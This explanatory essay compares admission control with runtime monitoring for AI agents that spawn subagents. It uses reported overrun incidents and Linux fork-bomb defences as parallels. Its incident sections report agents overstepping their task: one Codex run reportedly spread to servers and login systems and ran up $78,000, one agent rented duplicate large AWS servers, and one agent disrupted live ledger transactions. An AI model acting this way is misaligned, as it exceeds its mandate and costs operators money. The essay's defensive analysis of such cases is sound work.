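# Admission control versus runtime monitoring for AI agents that launch other agents

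## Agents that launch agents, and the two points at which to stop them

An AI agent is a language model that an ordinary program runs in a loop. The model itself only turns text into more text. The program, called the harness, sends the model a task, carries out any action the reply requests, such as running a command or searching the web, and sends back the result for another round. In many systems, one of the available actions is to start another agent, called a subagent. If subagents can launch their own subagents, one request can produce a tree of agents whose size nobody set in advance. Every agent in the tree costs money, and some have permission to change files or send data.

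Operators have two broad ways to contain the tree of agents. They can use admission control, where the harness blocks a launch before it happens, or runtime monitoring, where they measure the agents as they run and stop them when something goes wrong.

### The loop and the harness

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. Software converts that text into tokens, integers that index into the model's vocabulary, and the model generates new tokens. The output is either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request for an action. The harness executes any tool call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool call. A single turn can contain hundreds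 of tool calls, and each one lengthens the prompt, up to a maximum called the context window.

Two features of this arrangement matter for control. Model providers charge by the token, so the exact price of a call can't be known until the call has finished. The model's output also has no effect until the harness acts on it. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) reflects this second point in its definition, which requires a harness to supply a loop, an interface to tools, context management, and control mechanisms such as limits. A limit in the harness is code, so it applies whatever text the model produces. An instruction in the prompt is weaker. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers developers a sentence telling Claude to delegate less, but advises them to set hard limits as well because the sentence influences Claude's behavior without enforcing a limit.

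### One launch, step by step

The harness handles the launch of an agent like any other tool call. *Subagents*, by the software developer Simon Willison, describes a real example in which he asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to change how a blog displays edits to its chapters. The model began with a call to launch an "Explore" subagent. It wrote a prompt telling the subagent to find the templates, Python code, JavaScript and styles behind the current display, and listing the directories to search. The harness started a new agent with a fresh context and that prompt. After a few seconds, the subagent finished with a written summary that included the file and line numbers of the relevant function. The parent received the summary as the result of its tool call and had what it needed to start editing.

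Anthropic documents that the prompt string is ordinarily the only content a parent agent passes to its child, and that the parent receives only the child's final message. One variant, the fork, starts with a copy of the parent's conversation. By default, the launch returns immediately and the child's report arrives in a later turn, so a parent can start several children and keep working.

The harness can decline the model's request to launch a subagent before creating the new context. If it does, no subagent starts, and the parent agent receives the refusal as the tool's result, for example a message that the session has reached its limit on concurrent subagents.

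### Why the model picks the number

The main advantage of a subagent is its separate context. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide for Codex users, uses "context pollution" to mean that useful information gets buried under logs and search results, and "context rot" to mean that performance falls as the conversation fills with less relevant detail. Willison puts the usual context limit at about a million tokens and notes that benchmarks often show better results below 200,000. A subagent can read dozens of files and return a paragraph to the main agent. Subagents can also work in parallel, so that independent tasks take only as long as the slowest of them. A developer can give each subagent specialised instructions or a shorter list of tools, such as a code reviewer that can read files but not edit them. Using subagents costs more because each one makes its own model calls and does its own tool work.

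The model usually decides how many agents to launch while it runs, because the amount of work becomes clear only along the way. For example, a request to update every file that uses some function does not state how many files there are. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a system in which the parent launches subagents by direct tool calls when it has one to five items to process. For more items, it writes a script to launch them, so the number of children is set in code that did not exist when the run began. Each child is a complete harness that can launch its own subagents, up to a depth limit. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) trains models to judge when delegation is worthwhile, so the models determine how the tree branches. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes a model that writes scripts to run tens to hundreds of parallel subagents in a single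 session.

Some products involve a person more directly in the decision to launch agents. In mid-2026, OpenAI documented that Codex launched subagents only on explicit request. But a user could ask for one agent per row of a data file without knowing how many rows it had.

Models sometimes make bad decisions about launching agents. Willison quotes Anthropic's June 2025 account of building a research system whose early agents launched 50 subagents for simple queries. *LCM* (2026), a design for managing an agent's context, identifies a worse case, in which an agent hands its entire task to a child agent with an identical prompt, the child does the same, and the chain grows without any agent doing any work.

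### Deciding before the launch or during the run

In networking, "admission control" is a check, made before a connection opens, that there is enough capacity to carry it. With agents, the harness can allow, delay or refuse a launch or a paid model call before it happens. *L3M* (2026), a harness design, uses a simple form of this: when an agent requests a child, the harness checks the parent's permissions and remaining allowance of "fuel", and refuses a request that exceeds either. Runtime monitoring measures agents already at work, tracking things such as money spent, time elapsed or calls repeated, and can respond with an alert, a slowdown or a stop.

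The timing of the decision determines what information is available. At launch, the harness has the request, the parent's place in the tree, the number of agents running and the money left. It has no record of the child's behaviour because the child hasn't run yet. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026), a worked example that Anthropic published, illustrates how little a request reveals about cost. An agent with web access had to write an overview of a software market under a deliberately tiny cap of 10 cents. It hit the cap after 11 tool calls, while still gathering sources. Avilla raised the cap to $5, and the same session finished the job for a total of $1.83. Nothing in the prompt indicated that the job would cost $1.83 rather than 30 cents or $10. A monitor would have had the running total throughout, but only as the agent spent the money.

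Errors in the two approaches also have different consequences. A false refusal, where the harness turns away a useful and affordable launch, loses the work the child would have done. That loss is often recoverable. Anthropic reports that when the harness denies a tool call, Claude typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. When a monitor reacts late, stopping the agent does not recover money already spent or recall an email already sent.

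Monitors also make the opposite mistake and stop an agent that was doing well. The harm depends on what survives the stop. In Avilla's example, the session paused with its files and conversation intact and resumed the interrupted turn once the cap was raised. Docker's *Budget*, which documents a similar feature in the software company's agent tool, describes a stop that ends the run without offering to continue.

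*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) reports an experiment with a spending cap set too low for the sessions to operate under. A check before each call kept all 30 sessions within the cap by refusing to run them, while a baseline that counted the cost afterwards exceeded the cap in all 30. Exceeding the cap is one kind of error, and refusing to run the sessions may be another, depending on what the operator meant by the cap.

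### Four controls that are hard to place

Real controls do not always fit the definitions neatly. A workable test is whether the thing under decision has already started.

A depth cap is clearly a form of admission control. Depth is the number of launches between the root agent and a given descendant, and the harness compares it with a limit before the child exists. The check takes little compute, but depth doesn't indicate whether another layer would divide the work sensibly or just extend a pointless chain. *LCM* tries to distinguish the two by requiring each nested delegation to hand over strictly less than the caller's own responsibility. This is still an admission rule, but it depends on the content of the request.

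**A budget check before every model call** looks like monitoring, since it runs for as long as the agent does and reads a running total. But each decision falls before the money is spent. Write *B* for the budget, *S* for the spending so far and *c* for the most the next call could cost. The harness lets the call proceed only if

*S* + *c* ≤ *B*.

(If several agents share the budget, *S* also has to include the possible cost of calls still in progress.) This check is admission control applied to each model call instead of each agent. Its weakness is that *c* can be inaccurate. Khan's default estimate reserves four to six times the actual cost, so the check can reject calls that would have fit within the budget. For reasoning models, *c* may instead be too low, because providers bill for hidden tokens that the limit on output length does not cover.

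A spending cap that stops a run only after the run has crossed it doesn't fit neatly into either category. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents compares spending with the cap when a model response arrives, because the token count comes with the response. The response that crosses the cap therefore completes, and anything other subagents spend before they stop is added to the total. Avilla's session, capped at 10 cents, ended at 12 cents. The cap acts as monitoring for the call that crosses it and as admission control afterwards, because the harness then refuses further launches based on the measured total.

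Caps on a whole account or project behave similarly, with more lag. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, an enforced cap blocks new usage but lets requests in progress finish, and customers pay for any excess usage during the delay in cost reporting. According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, recorded spending can slightly exceed a "hard" limit because enforcement takes time to propagate.

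An email alert is a form of runtime monitoring that doesn't stop the agents itself. OpenAI's alerts, for example, send a notification while traffic continues. Someone has to read the message, believe it and find the right thing to switch off, and until then the tree of agents keeps growing.

The per-call check and the late cap are nearly the same. In a single agent, both can run after one response and before the next request. The per-call check blocks the request if *S* + *c* > *B* and the late cap blocks it if *S* ≥ *B*, so they differ only in the term *c*. Admission control and runtime monitoring therefore form a range, in which an operator can apply a check to a whole job, to each launch or to each call. As the unit shrinks, the decision comes later and relies more on measurement and less on guesswork, and a single mistake does less harm.

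Even checks on the smallest unit leave gaps. Docker's time limit takes effect between turns, so it cannot interrupt a tool that has already started. An agent can repeat the same failed search in two hundred cheap calls, each of which passes a budget check, and only a measurement across calls reveals the repetition.

### What it means for a control to scale

A control scales if it still works, with acceptable overhead, as trees of agents get larger, faster and deeper. It can scale in one of these respects but not in another.

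Giving each agent a separate allowance doesn't cap total spending, because the total grows with the number of agents. At 50 cents per agent, a run of 200 agents can spend $100 without breaking a rule. Docker gives this as the reason that agents which name the same budget share it.

When a control acts after a fixed delay, faster spending means more money is gone before it takes effect. If each agent spends 10 cents a minute and somebody reads the alert after half an hour, one agent will have spent $3 by then, and 200 agents will have spent $600. Spending can also pass the late cap, though by less, because each running agent may have a response in progress when the total reaches the limit.

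The number of agents multiplies with depth. If every agent launches five children, a tree of depth 1 has 6 agents and a tree of depth 3 has 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156. A concurrency limit restricts how many of the 156 run at once, but not the total. OpenAI warns Codex users that its cap on open threads does not remove the cost risk of deeper recursion. The fuel in *L3M* works better as depth increases, because each child's fuel is borrowed from its parent's, so a grandchild cannot add to the root's initial supply.

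"Bearable cost" includes time and human attention as well as money. Khan could bring the estimates down to roughly the actual cost by counting tokens exactly, but this added about 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call. That delay may be tolerable for one agent making a few dozen calls, but delays add up in a chain of agents that wait on each other. The looser estimate avoids these delays but ties up budget and makes false refusals more likely. Human attention runs out even sooner. Requiring a person to approve every launch would work well enough in a tree of 6 agents, but hardly anyone would keep reading the requests in a tree of 156.

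## How agent runs have overrun in practice

Most public evidence about agent overruns comes from bug reports that developers filed after an unexpected bill. Khan's catalogue of such reports, published in June 2026 together with the budget experiments, lists 63 confirmed overruns and 47 supplementary entries from 21 projects on GitHub. In 28 of the supplementary entries, maintainers acknowledge that a budget control is missing or broken. In another 14, users ask for one, and in the remaining 5, the evidence of an overrun is incomplete. News stories and personal accounts describe a few much larger bills from 2026.

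### How the catalogue came together

Khan started with popular agent projects that either offered a budget or token limit or had a bug report whose title mentioned runaway spending, then searched those projects' reports for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". A report qualified if it gave a dollar loss or a multiplication of tokens, if it described a specific mechanism, or if a maintainer acknowledged the wider problem, so some entries include no dollar amount.

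A second rater, who had not seen the catalogue before, labelled the entries again without access to the original labels. Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. If *A* is the share of cases on which they agree and *E* is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*).

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The two raters disagreed on 12 of 113 ratings, so *A* is about 0.89. Given how often each label occurs, they would agree on about 35% of ratings by chance. That gives the kappa of 0.837 that Khan reports, which is high for this sort of work.

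The raters chose among four labels, though: a bug that the project later fixed, an unfixed bug, a feature request, and a maintainer's statement about the problem. The split into 63 confirmed overruns and 47 other entries can't be derived from those labels alone, so the 0.837 agreement figure is stronger evidence for the labels than for the count of 63. The raters had most trouble telling feature requests from unfixed bugs, since a title like "Can we control X?" could be either.

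The catalogue shows that overruns recur across independently built projects, but it can't show how often they happen, because Khan chose projects partly for having budget problems and nobody counted the runs that went well. It also omits closed-source products and failures that companies dealt with privately.

To test whether the search terms had created the pattern, Khan took 20 popular agent projects, chosen without filtering for budget problems, and read 186 of their 3,461 reports. Twelve of the projects had at least one qualifying report. The pattern is therefore less likely to be an artefact of the search, although only one person rated these reports. The result doesn't give a failure rate, because a project with one bad run in a million would still count among the 12.

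The catalogue has 18 entries from 2023, 25 from 2024, 52 from 2025 and 15 from the first four months of 2026. Khan does not treat these totals as evidence of acceleration, because the number of agent projects and users also grew over the same period.

Khan observes that in every catalogued case, at least one user had paid for the overrun before anyone prevented it. A collection of bug reports would show this pattern even if limits usually worked, because people rarely file a report when a limit prevents an overrun. The claim that fixes arrive after the loss is better supported. Several projects repaired the fault within two days of the report, but the user who filed it had already spent the money.

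### Which mechanisms recur

Khan also sorted all 110 entries by the main mechanism behind the cost.

| Main mechanism | Entries | Projects affected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Poor visibility of cost | 22 | 9 |
| Growing context | 13 | 7 |
| Growth in stored data | 13 | 5 |
| No budget feature | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation fan-out | 11 | 6 |
| Provider settings silently dropped | 6 | 3 |
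| Images and other media | 6 | 2 |

An agent in a retry loop repeats a failing step, and attempts that cost a few cents each add up. Growing context makes each call more expensive than the last. In one extreme case, a component that kept notes on an agent's work sent up to two million tokens in a single call. Media can have a similar effect. One image, converted to text, overflowed a model's context 31 times over.

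The raters agreed much less on these mechanisms, with a kappa of 0.44. The categories overlap. For example, an agent that retries a step while its conversation gets longer fits two of them. The raters identified poor cost visibility and media reliably, but other raters could get different counts for the remaining categories.

Even so, most of the recorded overruns did not come from launching subagents. Delegation accounts for 11 of the 110 entries, or 10%, and a new rater would have to move 45 more into that category to make it the cause of a majority. The dates are a better reason for caution, because 95 of the entries are from before 2026 and are therefore weak evidence about newer harnesses in which a model can write a script that launches hundreds of subagents.

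Khan describes the pattern shared by the 11 delegation entries as a race between subagents that draw on one budget, so these entries are also less about the size of the tree than their name suggests. Suppose a tree has $1 left and five subagents are each about to make a 60-cent call. If all five check the balance before any deducts its cost, every check passes and the calls cost $3 in total. A lower cap on fan-out would reduce the overshoot, but two subagents are enough to cause it.

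Judging by the table, limits on spending are a better control than limits on launches. A depth cap, for example, does nothing about a single agent in a retry loop. Khan argues that a spending cap would bound the loss from all eight mechanisms.

The 22 entries on cost visibility complicate that argument, because a cap applies only to usage that the software records. Khan's method assumes accurate usage data, and Khan cites reports of providers omitting usage in one framework, Pydantic AI. A monitor that reads the same figures would miss the same spending. A limit on the number of calls is cruder, but it needs no price data and would still hold when the cost record is wrong.

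Most of the sums in the catalogue are modest. In the most expensive case, one user lost about $2,150. Another spent $235 in four days on Claude Code because of a fault in compaction, the step that shortens a long conversation to fit in the context window.

### Loops inside one agent

A similar loop cost a global financial-services company about $50,000 in under an hour. Mandiant, Google Cloud's security consultancy, reported the case in *AI risk and resilience* (2026). Pogorelec (2026) brought it to the trade press in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, and Churchill (2026) retells it in detail in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*.

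A company used an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger and gave it read and write access to billing databases. The agent came across a corrupted null value (a field that should have marked missing data), and the tool for formatting the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the problem, making more than 15,000 calls and disrupting live transactions.

Churchill blames the loss on the lack of a ceiling that would halt the agent, and mentions no limit in force on spending, call rate or retries. The account describes no subagents, so caps on depth or fan-out would have made no difference. Each call cost about $3.30, and the agent made at least 250 calls a minute. A $500 budget checked before each call would have stopped it after about 150 calls, in well under a minute.

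Churchill also argues that dashboards and alerts could not have helped, since the run would be over before anyone read them. That seems right for alerts that wait for a person, but it doesn't hold for monitoring in general. An automatic monitor that detected the call rate and shut the agent down after two minutes would have held the bill to roughly $1,700, which is more than $500 but a small fraction of $50,000.

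Neither control would have reliably protected the ledger, because the agent could have damaged a transaction in its first few calls. The disrupted transactions therefore called for a different limit than the financial loss, though both had the same trigger. In Churchill's view, the task required the agent only to read the ledger and at most to propose changes for a person or a second check to apply.

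Sometimes the loop may be in the harness itself. In a post titled *GPT-5.6* on OpenAI's community forum, a Codex user described a session on July 29, 2026, that made about 25,000 calls and restarted 76 times without producing anything. After reading the local logs, the user suspected that the program had become stuck restarting and compacting its context. This is one person's diagnosis, but larger jobs with several agents had finished normally earlier that month, so the volume of work doesn't seem to explain the failure.

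In this case, the user's plan did limit usage in each period, and the run consumed the whole allowance. The limit kept the loss from growing but left nothing for useful work until the next period. The first signs of trouble were a slow machine and a window that kept going blank, rather than any cost alert. The case is also a reason to keep at least one limit outside the harness, because a counter inside a faulty harness may reset each time the harness restarts, while the provider continues to count usage.

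Agents can also overrun while waiting. The software company Relux Works examined 3,808 of its Codex sessions and found that 52 of them, about 1.4%, had used half of all input tokens. Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* traces this to "goal mode", a setting that restarts the model 0.03 seconds after each turn. An agent waiting for a long job kept checking on it, and each check reread a context of hundreds of thousands of tokens. At 300,000 tokens per check, 100 checks process 30 million tokens. A launch limit would not prevent this, and a budget would end the waiting only after the agent had wasted the money. A forced pause between checks would address the cause.

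### When the agent multiplies servers

An agent can also create a runaway number of things other than agents. In May 2026, an operator told an agent to scan DN42, an experimental hobbyist network, and gave it a deadline and full access to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud account. Lan Tian's *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026) describes the incident from the network's side, while InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) focuses on the bill.

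The agent decided that it needed five large servers, each with 48 virtual processors, along with other infrastructure. It then applied its setup template repeatedly, which duplicated all of this infrastructure. Community members estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job. The operator found out a day later, when AWS charged the card $6,531.30. AWS later agreed to reduce the bill to $1,894. The agent's decisions may not explain the entire charge, because Lan Tian also describes attempts by people on the network to mislead the agent and waste its outbound traffic.

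A harness that counted subagents would not have caught this, because the agent was renting servers through ordinary tool calls. The limit had to be in the cloud account, but according to InfoQ, the agent's credential had unrestricted rights to create resources and no spending limit. An AWS budget alert would probably have come too late, because it relies on cost data that can lag actual use by up to 24 hours.

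Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends account policies that forbid expensive types of server. Under such a policy, AWS would have refused the agent's first request for a large machine. The policy does not by itself limit how many servers an agent can start, so stopping an agent that kept reapplying a template full of small servers would still require a cap on their number.

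Schmidt also suggests monitoring actions instead of costs. AWS's activity log records a request to start a server within minutes, while the price may not appear until the next day. The agent spent about $270 an hour on average, so an operator who responded to an alert within half an hour would have lost about $140. At the accounting agent's pace, the same half hour would have cost at least $25,000.

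InfoQ pairs the DN42 case with that of a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month and was charged $14,000 for a single day. Thieves had used the agency's stolen access keys to buy calls to Claude models. Because no agent of the agency's had run away, the case doesn't belong in a count of agent overruns. But the same delay in billing data helped to hide it, and a budget alert can't respond to spending by either a thief or a looping agent until that spending appears in the data.

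### The reported run with 826 child tasks

*OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) reports that a user asked Codex on July 10 to check the interface of one part of a product. The agent reportedly opened 826 child tasks and extended the work to the product's servers, login system and release process. These launches are central to the widely shared $78,000 figure, but the evidence is thin because the story rests on a single news article about an unnamed user.

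The $78,000 is an estimate of token costs, not an invoiced amount, and it is hard to reconcile with another figure in the same article. Cross writes that counters on the user's machine recorded about 147.9 billion tokens for just 104 of the tasks.

Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that the developer Peter Steinberger had run up $1,305,088.81 in OpenAI charges over 30 days for 603 billion tokens, or about $2.16 per million. At that average price, the 104 tasks alone would have cost around $320,000, about four times the $78,000 estimate for the whole run. Prices differ between models, and the local counters may have counted reused text many times over, so the estimate is at best a rough indication.

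At the time, Codex normally launched subagents only on request. Cross reports that this user had an alpha build, an early test version, so a fault in unfinished software is a plausible explanation. If so, the case is poor evidence of how Codex normally behaves, but it is still a fair test of which limits could contain a launch fault.

The user had no spending cap or alert with either OpenAI or a bank. Cross points to the lack of a limit on recursion depth or number of steps. The article does not describe the shape of the tree, so it is unclear whether a depth cap would have helped. If the first agent opened all 826 tasks itself, the tree had a depth of 1, and even a strict depth cap would have let every task through. A concurrency limit would only have slowed the spending and given the user more time to notice.

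A separate allowance for each task would not have been much better, because the estimate works out at about $94 per task and an allowance of $100 could have permitted nearly all of the spending. A cap on total launches or a single budget for the whole run would have worked for any shape of tree. With a cap of 20 launches and the same average cost, the child tasks would have cost about $1,900. Cross does not say when the user noticed the run, only that the story became public on September 26, eleven weeks later.

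Steinberger's bill is many times larger, yet nothing had gone wrong. A team of three was deliberately running about 100 Codex instances to review code, look for security flaws and sort bug reports for OpenClaw, an open-source project, and OpenAI, Steinberger's employer, covered the cost. Spending on the account was nearly $20,000 on the day Steinberger posted the figures. A useful alarm threshold has to start from what the particular job should cost. An alarm set at $10,000 a day would have been a false alarm for that team, and would have come far too late for someone who wanted an interface checked.

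## How operating systems contain processes that copy themselves

Programs that multiply out of control are much older than AI agents. On Linux and other Unix-like systems, a process (a running program) starts another by calling `fork`, which copies the caller. A fork bomb is a process that forks in an endless loop. Every copy runs the same loop, so one process becomes two, then four, and after 15 doublings there are 32,768.

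The kernel, the part of the operating system that manages processes and memory, records each process in a table of limited size. A fork bomb fills the table or uses up the memory, so other programs can't start or run properly. Corbet (2011), in *Fighting fork bombs*, notes that people sometimes create one by accident. An accidental fork bomb is the closer parallel to an agent tree that grows because of a bug or a badly worded task.

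### Why killing processes by hand usually fails

The Linux developer Hiroyuki Kamezawa had to cut the power to a test machine after setting off a fork bomb on it. The bomb created processes much faster than `pkill`, a command that kills processes by name, could remove them (Kamezawa, 2011, *A forkbomb killer and mm tracking system*).

This is difficult partly because `pkill` is itself a program and needs a free place in the process table. The Linux kernel documentation's *Process Number Controller* gives an example in which a group is limited to one process, the shell (the program that reads typed commands). The shell can't start another program, even to print a line of text. Commands built into the shell still work because they need no new process, but an administrator without an open shell can't start one.

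Fork bombs also replace copies that are killed. Suppose a limit holds a fork bomb at 100 copies and an administrator kills ten a second. Each kill frees a place under the limit, and a surviving copy fills it almost at once by creating a new process. The count stays near 100 for as long as the administrator continues at that rate.

It may not even be clear which processes to kill. When a parent exits, the kernel reassigns its children to the system's first process, so the record of which process launched them disappears. In a well-known one-line fork bomb, the parents exit before memory runs out. Kamezawa's first automatic killer followed the links from child to parent, so it could not stop this bomb.

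### Counting processes by user

The older defence on Linux is to refuse the fork, using a per-user limit on the number of processes called RLIMIT_NPROC. According to the Linux man-pages' *getrlimit(2)*, a fork fails with the error EAGAIN if the caller's user already has as many processes as the caller's limit allows. Linux counts threads, the separate strands of work inside a process, so one program with many threads counts many times toward the limit. Child processes inherit the limit, and an ordinary process can't raise it above a fixed ceiling, so a process can't escape it by forking.

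A process limit set on one program still counts everything its user runs. Suppose a user has a web server with 80 processes and starts a script with a limit of 50. The script's first fork fails, even though the script hasn't created any processes. If the user raises the limit to 200, the script works, but a fork bomb in it can now make about 120 copies. Once it does, a web server under the same limit can't start new processes either.

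RLIMIT_NPROC does not apply to processes that run as root, the administrator's account, or that have either of two administrative privileges. This exemption helps an administrator log in and clean up, but it also means the limit does not stop a runaway program with the same privileges.

### Counting processes by group

Linux can also apply limits to a control group, or cgroup, which is a set of processes that it manages together. Groups can contain other groups. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the kernel's reference document on cgroups, specifies that a new process starts in the group of the process that forked it. A parent's exit doesn't change its children's membership, so the group still includes descendants that can no longer be traced through parent links.

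The pids controller caps the number of processes in a group, including those in its subgroups. Memory limits alone would not be enough, because a fork bomb is likely to use up the available process numbers before it reaches a memory limit.

The controller's code, by Sarai (2015), adds one to the group's count when a process forks, then compares the new count with the group's limit. If the count is within the limit, the code repeats the step for the parent group, and so on up the tree. If any count is too high, it reverses all the additions and the fork fails with EAGAIN. With *n* for a group's current count and *L* for its limit, the fork succeeds only if

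*n* + 1 ≤ *L*

in the process's own group and in every group above it that has a limit.

Each addition is atomic, so two forks can't both read the old count before either updates it. The delegation overruns in Khan's catalogue happened because there was no such step. The kernel avoids the problem by adding to the count before checking it. In rare cases this causes a false refusal, because a fork that is about to fail briefly takes a place that another fork could have used.

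Suppose a group has a limit of 100 and two subgroups, A and B, each with a limit of 70. All the processes are in the subgroups.

| Event | A (limit 70) | B (limit 70) | Whole group (limit 100) | Outcome |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Normal work | 60 | 30 | 90 | Forks succeed |
| A fork bomb starts in A | 70 | 30 | 100 | Ten forks succeed, then A's limit blocks the rest |
| A process in B forks | 70 | 30 | 100 | The whole group's limit blocks it |
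| The process moves to a new, unlimited subgroup of B and forks | 70 | 30 | 100 | The whole group's limit still blocks it |
| An administrator moves ten outside processes into B | 70 | 40 | 110 | The move succeeds |

The limit of 100 protects the rest of the machine from A, but it doesn't protect B, which is stuck at 30 processes. This can happen because Linux allows the two subgroup limits to add up to 140. Limits of 60 for A and 40 for B would guarantee B its share, but they would also cause some false refusals, because A could not use B's spare places even when B was idle.

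Nesting groups doesn't let processes escape a limit, because every fork counts against all the groups above it. Linux can also cap how deeply groups nest and how many subgroups a group has, but both caps are off by default and aren't needed to contain the processes.

The controller checks its limit only when a process forks, so it does not block moving an existing process into a full group, as the last row of the table shows. An administrator can also set the limit below the current count, and the kernel will not kill any processes. In the example, 11 processes would have to exit before a fork could succeed again. A user who controls only part of the tree can't move in processes from elsewhere, because a move requires write access to a group that contains both the origin and the destination.

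The controller also doesn't limit the total number of processes created over time. If each process forks one child and exits, the chain can continue forever with only one or two processes alive at a time. In February 2011, the developer Max Kellermann proposed a different controller that would limit the number of forks, and Kamezawa (2011) reviewed it in *new cgroup controller "fork"*. That limit would have stopped the chain, but it would also eventually stop a healthy server that starts a short-lived process for every request. Counting live processes makes sense for an operating system because a process that exits frees its memory and its place in the process table.

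### When memory runs out

Linux is less strict about memory. Programs often request more than they use, so the kernel normally grants more than the machine has and refuses only obviously excessive requests. The Linux kernel documentation's *Overcommit Accounting* also describes a strict mode, in which the total granted can't exceed the swap space (disk space that serves as extra memory) plus, by default, half of the physical memory. On a machine with 16 GB of memory and 4 GB of swap, that limit is 12 GB. Strict mode is admission control, and it has the usual drawback of refusing requests for memory that the program might never have used.

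In the normal mode, processes can together try to use more memory than the system has. The kernel then runs its out-of-memory killer, which chooses a process to kill. It gives each candidate a score from 0 to 1,000, based mainly on the share of its allowed memory that the process uses. A process that uses half scores 500, according to the Arch Linux manual page *proc_pid_oom_score_adj(5)*. Administrators can adjust the score or exempt a process altogether.

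Linux's out-of-memory killer works for a single process that has grown too large, but badly for a fork bomb. Suppose 5,000 copies together use half of a machine's memory. Each uses 0.01% and scores close to zero, while a database that uses 30% scores about 300, so the killer ends the database first. Older versions of Linux raised the score of a process with many children, but the kernel dropped that factor in version 2.6.36, according to Arch Linux's *proc_pid_oom_score(5)*.

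Several developers have tried to make the out-of-memory killer identify a whole tree of processes. Hunt (2005), in *oom lca*, proposed looking for a common ancestor of the offending processes. Kamezawa's 2011 version kept a history of process launches, even after the parents had exited. Every 30 seconds, it discarded the older history unless memory was short or the number of processes was growing. When memory ran out, it scored each process in the history by adding up the processes and memory beneath it. If the highest-scoring process had at least ten descendants, it killed that process and all its descendants.

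Kamezawa reported that this removed every fork bomb in the tests, though with swap enabled it was hard to do automatically. Other developers objected to the overhead of keeping the history, and Corbet thought a threshold of ten seemed low. One of Kamezawa's test "bombs" was an ordinary but careless command that compiles the Linux kernel with no cap on parallel jobs.

Woods (2002), in *Re: Fork bomb protection patch*, had already argued on a mailing list for NetBSD, another Unix-like system, that the kernel can't distinguish a fork bomb from a legitimate heavy workload by watching it. Woods thought it didn't need to, because limits exist to give each user a fair share, and a user who uses that share for a fork bomb harms nobody else. The argument is convincing where someone can say in advance what a fair share is. It is weaker when the limit has to be generous, because a large allowance allows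 a lot of waste.

If a control group's memory use passes its `memory.high` threshold, the kernel slows the group's processes and tries to reclaim memory, without calling the out-of-memory killer. Heo recommends this setting when a separate program is watching the group, because the slowdown leaves time to grant more memory or end the job. The threshold isn't a hard limit, and the group can exceed it under extreme conditions.

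### Freezing or killing a whole group

A fork bomb keeps running after a refused fork because its copies ignore the error and try again, using processor time. Someone still has to remove them, but the limit keeps the machine usable in the meantime. The pids controller also counts its refusals and can notify another program when the count changes, so a monitor can treat a burst of refused forks as an alarm.

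Freezing the group keeps its processes from replacing killed copies. Writing a 1 to the file `cgroup.freeze` stops every process in the group and its subgroups until someone unfreezes them. A frozen process can't fork but can still be killed, so the administrator can kill the processes in any order. The administrator can also inspect the group first and unfreeze it if the alarm was false. Setting the group's process limit to zero would also prevent replacements, but existing copies would keep running until killed.

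Freezing a control group takes time, and a developer of systemd, the program that manages services on many Linux machines, gave this as a reason not to freeze a group before killing it. The comment (mezcalero, 2021, in *A "kill" button for control groups*) appeared while Linux was gaining a more direct way to kill a group.

Writing a 1 to a control group's `cgroup.kill` file, which Brauner (2021) introduced in *cgroup: introduce cgroup.kill*, kills every process in the group and its subgroups. To catch child processes that were still being created, Brauner had the kernel mark the group, send a kill signal to each member and then clear the mark. Any child that joined the group while it was marked was killed immediately.

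*Maybe a race window in cgroup.kill?* (Heo, 2025) described a gap in the design. When a process forks, it first checks for a kill signal, and its child joins the group later. If the signal arrived just after the check, and the kernel cleared the mark just before the child joined, the child survived, and a single surviving process can restart a fork bomb.

Butt's repair, *cgroup: fix race between fork and cgroup.kill*, replaced the mark with a number that rises by one at each kill and never decreases. The kernel records the number when a fork begins and checks it when the child joins the cgroup. If the number has changed, the kernel kills the child. The race had existed for more than three years in code that experienced kernel developers had written and reviewed specifically with fork bombs in mind, so it is probably worth testing a new "stop all agents" button while launches are in progress.

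### What carries over to agents

Speed is the most obvious difference. A fork usually takes well under a millisecond, while an agent launch takes seconds because a model has to respond before the new agent can do anything. Every response also costs money, whereas a fork costs almost nothing.

Suppose a fork bomb doubles every millisecond and an agent tree doubles every ten seconds. The fork bomb passes 1,000 processes in 10 milliseconds, before anyone could notice, while the agent tree takes 100 seconds to reach the same number. If an automatic monitor stopped the tree after 30 seconds, there would be only eight agents. A person who took half an hour to answer an alert would be as helpless as Kamezawa was.

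Launching many children per agent removes much of this extra time, so designers of a monitor can't assume that the number of agents will double slowly. If every agent launches 100 children at once and each generation takes ten seconds, the tree has 1 + 100 + 10,000 = 10,101 agents after 20 seconds.

Acting late also recovers less with agents than with processes. Killing a fork bomb frees the machine's memory, and even a forced restart causes only downtime and the loss of unsaved work, but the money an agent tree has spent is gone. A cap on live agents is therefore a weaker control than a cap on live processes, because a long chain of agents that run one at a time can spend any amount. Kellermann's proposal to limit total forks is awkward for servers but suits agents better.

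The pids controller's method of counting works well for agents. A harness can atomically count each launch against the limits of the parent and every agent above it, and refuse the launch if it would exceed any of those limits. It can also permanently label each agent with its tree, so that agents remain traceable after their parents finish. Deeper trees require more additions per check, but these take negligible computation compared with a model call.

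Refusing a launch may also be more effective against an agent than against a fork bomb, because a model can use the error message to change course, while a fork bomb ignores it. But the model may keep sending requests, so the harness still has to limit them.

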